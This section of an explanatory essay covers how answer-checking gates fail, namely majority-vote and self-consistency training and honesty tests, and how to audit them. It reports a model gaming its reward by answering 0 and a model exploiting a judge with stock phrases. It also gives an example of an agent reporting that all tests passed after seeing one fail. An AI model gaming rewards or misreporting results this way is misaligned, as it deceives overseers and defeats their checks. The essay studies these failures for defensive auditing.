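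### When the gate's verdict becomes a reward

A developer can also train a model by rewarding answers that pass a gate. A false answer that passes then gets the same reward as a true one. With the self-consistency check from the worked example, training would reward 120 repeated errors but not 80 right answers.

Majority-vote training is very close to this. The model samples several answers to a question, and training rewards each one that matches the most common answer, so the developer needs no labelled answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models this way on multiple-choice questions. The models tended to settle on one answer to each question, and on hard questions that answer was often wrong. If two answers start with similar probabilities, a few chance samples can make either one more likely, and the reward then widens the gap. In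 one simulated case, the answer that started second won 30 percent of the time. Among 1,792 questions on which an answer had reached a probability of 95 percent, no other answer overtook it during further training.

This process turns scattered errors into repeated ones, which the same check can no longer detect. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked it in Qwen2.5 7B on competition mathematics. Agreement between samples rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with correct labels, but accuracy didn't rise with it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its method monitors how often the leading answer changes, because these changes can become less frequent before lock-in.

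The model can also learn to give consistent answers that don't address the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), after long training, the self-consistency reward rose suddenly and accuracy collapsed. The model had started giving nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5 3B. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a problem about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times.

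Majority-vote training often improves accuracy, though, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines many questions into one change to the model's weights. In five small models working on mathematics, they compared this change with the one that correct labels would have produced. On average the two pointed in the same direction, even though some majority answers were wrong. The errors on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

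In one of these models, they also flipped 20 percent of the correct labels. Flipping them at random left the direction of training intact, but flipping them according to the length of the response reduced the similarity to correct training from about 1 to 0.29. They therefore expect majority-vote training to fail where errors have a common pattern, as with widely held misconceptions. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often it makes them.

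Training can thus make a model more accurate and its gate less useful. Suppose majority-vote training makes the model consistent on 60 questions where it used to give scattered wrong answers, which the self-consistency check blocked. The model now answers half of these questions correctly and repeats the same wrong answer on the other half. The 80 right answers that the check used to block also become consistent. The model now makes 170 errors instead of 200, but the check releases 990 answers, of which 160 are wrong. Selective risk rises from 15.3 to 16.2 percent, only slightly below the 17 percent error rate without the check.

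Wilson and colleagues' own experiment partly fits this pattern. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model's most common answer was right on 77.2 percent of mathematics problems in a test set, up from 74.7 percent. Training with correct labels raised this to 84.5 percent. On the training questions, the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points, but hardly changed in the run with correct labels.

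Other checks have different blind spots that training can exploit. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge model tended to approve responses that opened with certain stock phrases. After another model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of its outputs were "Thought Process:". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead checks responses against evidence, rewarding the model only if a judge finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents. This check is harder to satisfy with consistency alone, and the model can also earn the reward by admitting that it doesn't know. But if the documents don't address a false claim, the judge finds no contradiction and the claim goes unpunished.

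### Why a sincere falsehood passes an honesty test

A developer could also test honesty directly, by comparing what a model says with what it judges to be true. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define an *honesty bug* as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment when it is supposed to communicate faithfully. For a claim *p*, a bug exists if

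S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p)

Here S(j, p) is 1 if the model judges the claim p true and 0 if it judges it false, and S(y, p) is 1 if the model's output affirms the claim and 0 if it denies it. Suppose an agent runs a set of software tests and notes in its reasoning that one failed, but then reports that all of them passed. For the claim that all the tests passed, S(j, p) is 0 and S(y, p) is 1, so this is an honesty bug.

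If a model cites a reference that doesn't exist but judges it to be real, both values are 1. Xiao and colleagues explicitly exclude this case because the claim, though false, agrees with the model's judgment. All 72 errors that pass both checks in the worked example could pass a perfect honesty test for the same reason.

Tests of lie detectors often exclude honest mistakes on purpose. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions, some of which implied that the user meant to cause harm. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in a neutral version and wrongly when the user seemed malicious. This selection shows that the model had the right answer available and removes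 questions on which it was simply mistaken.

Across five such settings, asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and a version trained for honesty reached 0.88. These figures don't indicate how well the method would detect sincere errors.

An honesty test might catch some errors that fall between lies and sincere mistakes. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B named Greenland's national animal correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. Comparing the answers would reveal the inconsistency, but failed recall could have caused it rather than an intention to deceive. Wang and colleagues would still count a statement as a lie if the model was confused at the time but would recognise the statement as false in most other contexts.

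The judgment itself is hard to observe in a closed model. Xiao and colleagues accept only the model's original reasoning text as direct evidence, but a service may return a summary instead, or no reasoning at all. A tester can ask follow-up questions, but the model may have changed its judgment by then. Xiao and colleagues call the result "inconclusive" when the evidence is insufficient, and an operator shouldn't count this as a pass.

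### Auditing a gate

The operator can't tell from a gate's scores how many errors it misses, and so has to check a sample of answers against the facts. Released answers with high agreement are the most important to sample, because repeated errors end up there. If the operator samples 200 of the 752 answers that pass both checks in the worked example, about 19 will be wrong, which puts the true error rate between roughly 6 and 14 percent. Even if none of the 200 were wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

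The operator also needs to sample the blocked answers. Otherwise it is impossible to calculate a miss rate, which is the share of all errors that the gate releases. To sort the errors into repeated and scattered ones, the operator can ask each question again, using fresh samples that played no part in the gate's decision. In the worked example, a full audit would produce these miss rates:

| Type of error | Self-consistency | Self-consistency and second model |
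|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 92% | 55% |
| Scattered | 14% | 0% |
| All errors | 65% | 36% |

The overall rates depend on the mix of errors, while the separate rates for each type of error show where the gate is weak. An operator can estimate how much another check would add by testing it on the errors that the existing checks let through.

A random sample may contain few shared misconceptions, so the audit should deliberately add some. Famous ones are too easy a test, since post-training has made models less likely to repeat them. Errors that users or staff have already caught are more useful, especially on subjects with little web coverage. These results should be kept separate from those of the random sample, since they show whether a known kind of error gets through, not how common it is.

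People also need to check the answer key. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses graded by exact matching and found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't a general error rate, and a single person reviewed labels that ChatGPT had suggested. Still, such mistakes can distort an audit. If 30 of the 720 right answers that pass the self-consistency check were marked wrong, the measured selective risk would be 18.8 percent instead of 15.3, and those 30 answers would look like repeated errors. A judge model that shares the answering model's errors would instead make the measured risk too low.

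The operator should repeat the audit whenever the answering model changes. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker that used no reference answers rejected 68 percent of the weakest model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of the strongest model's.
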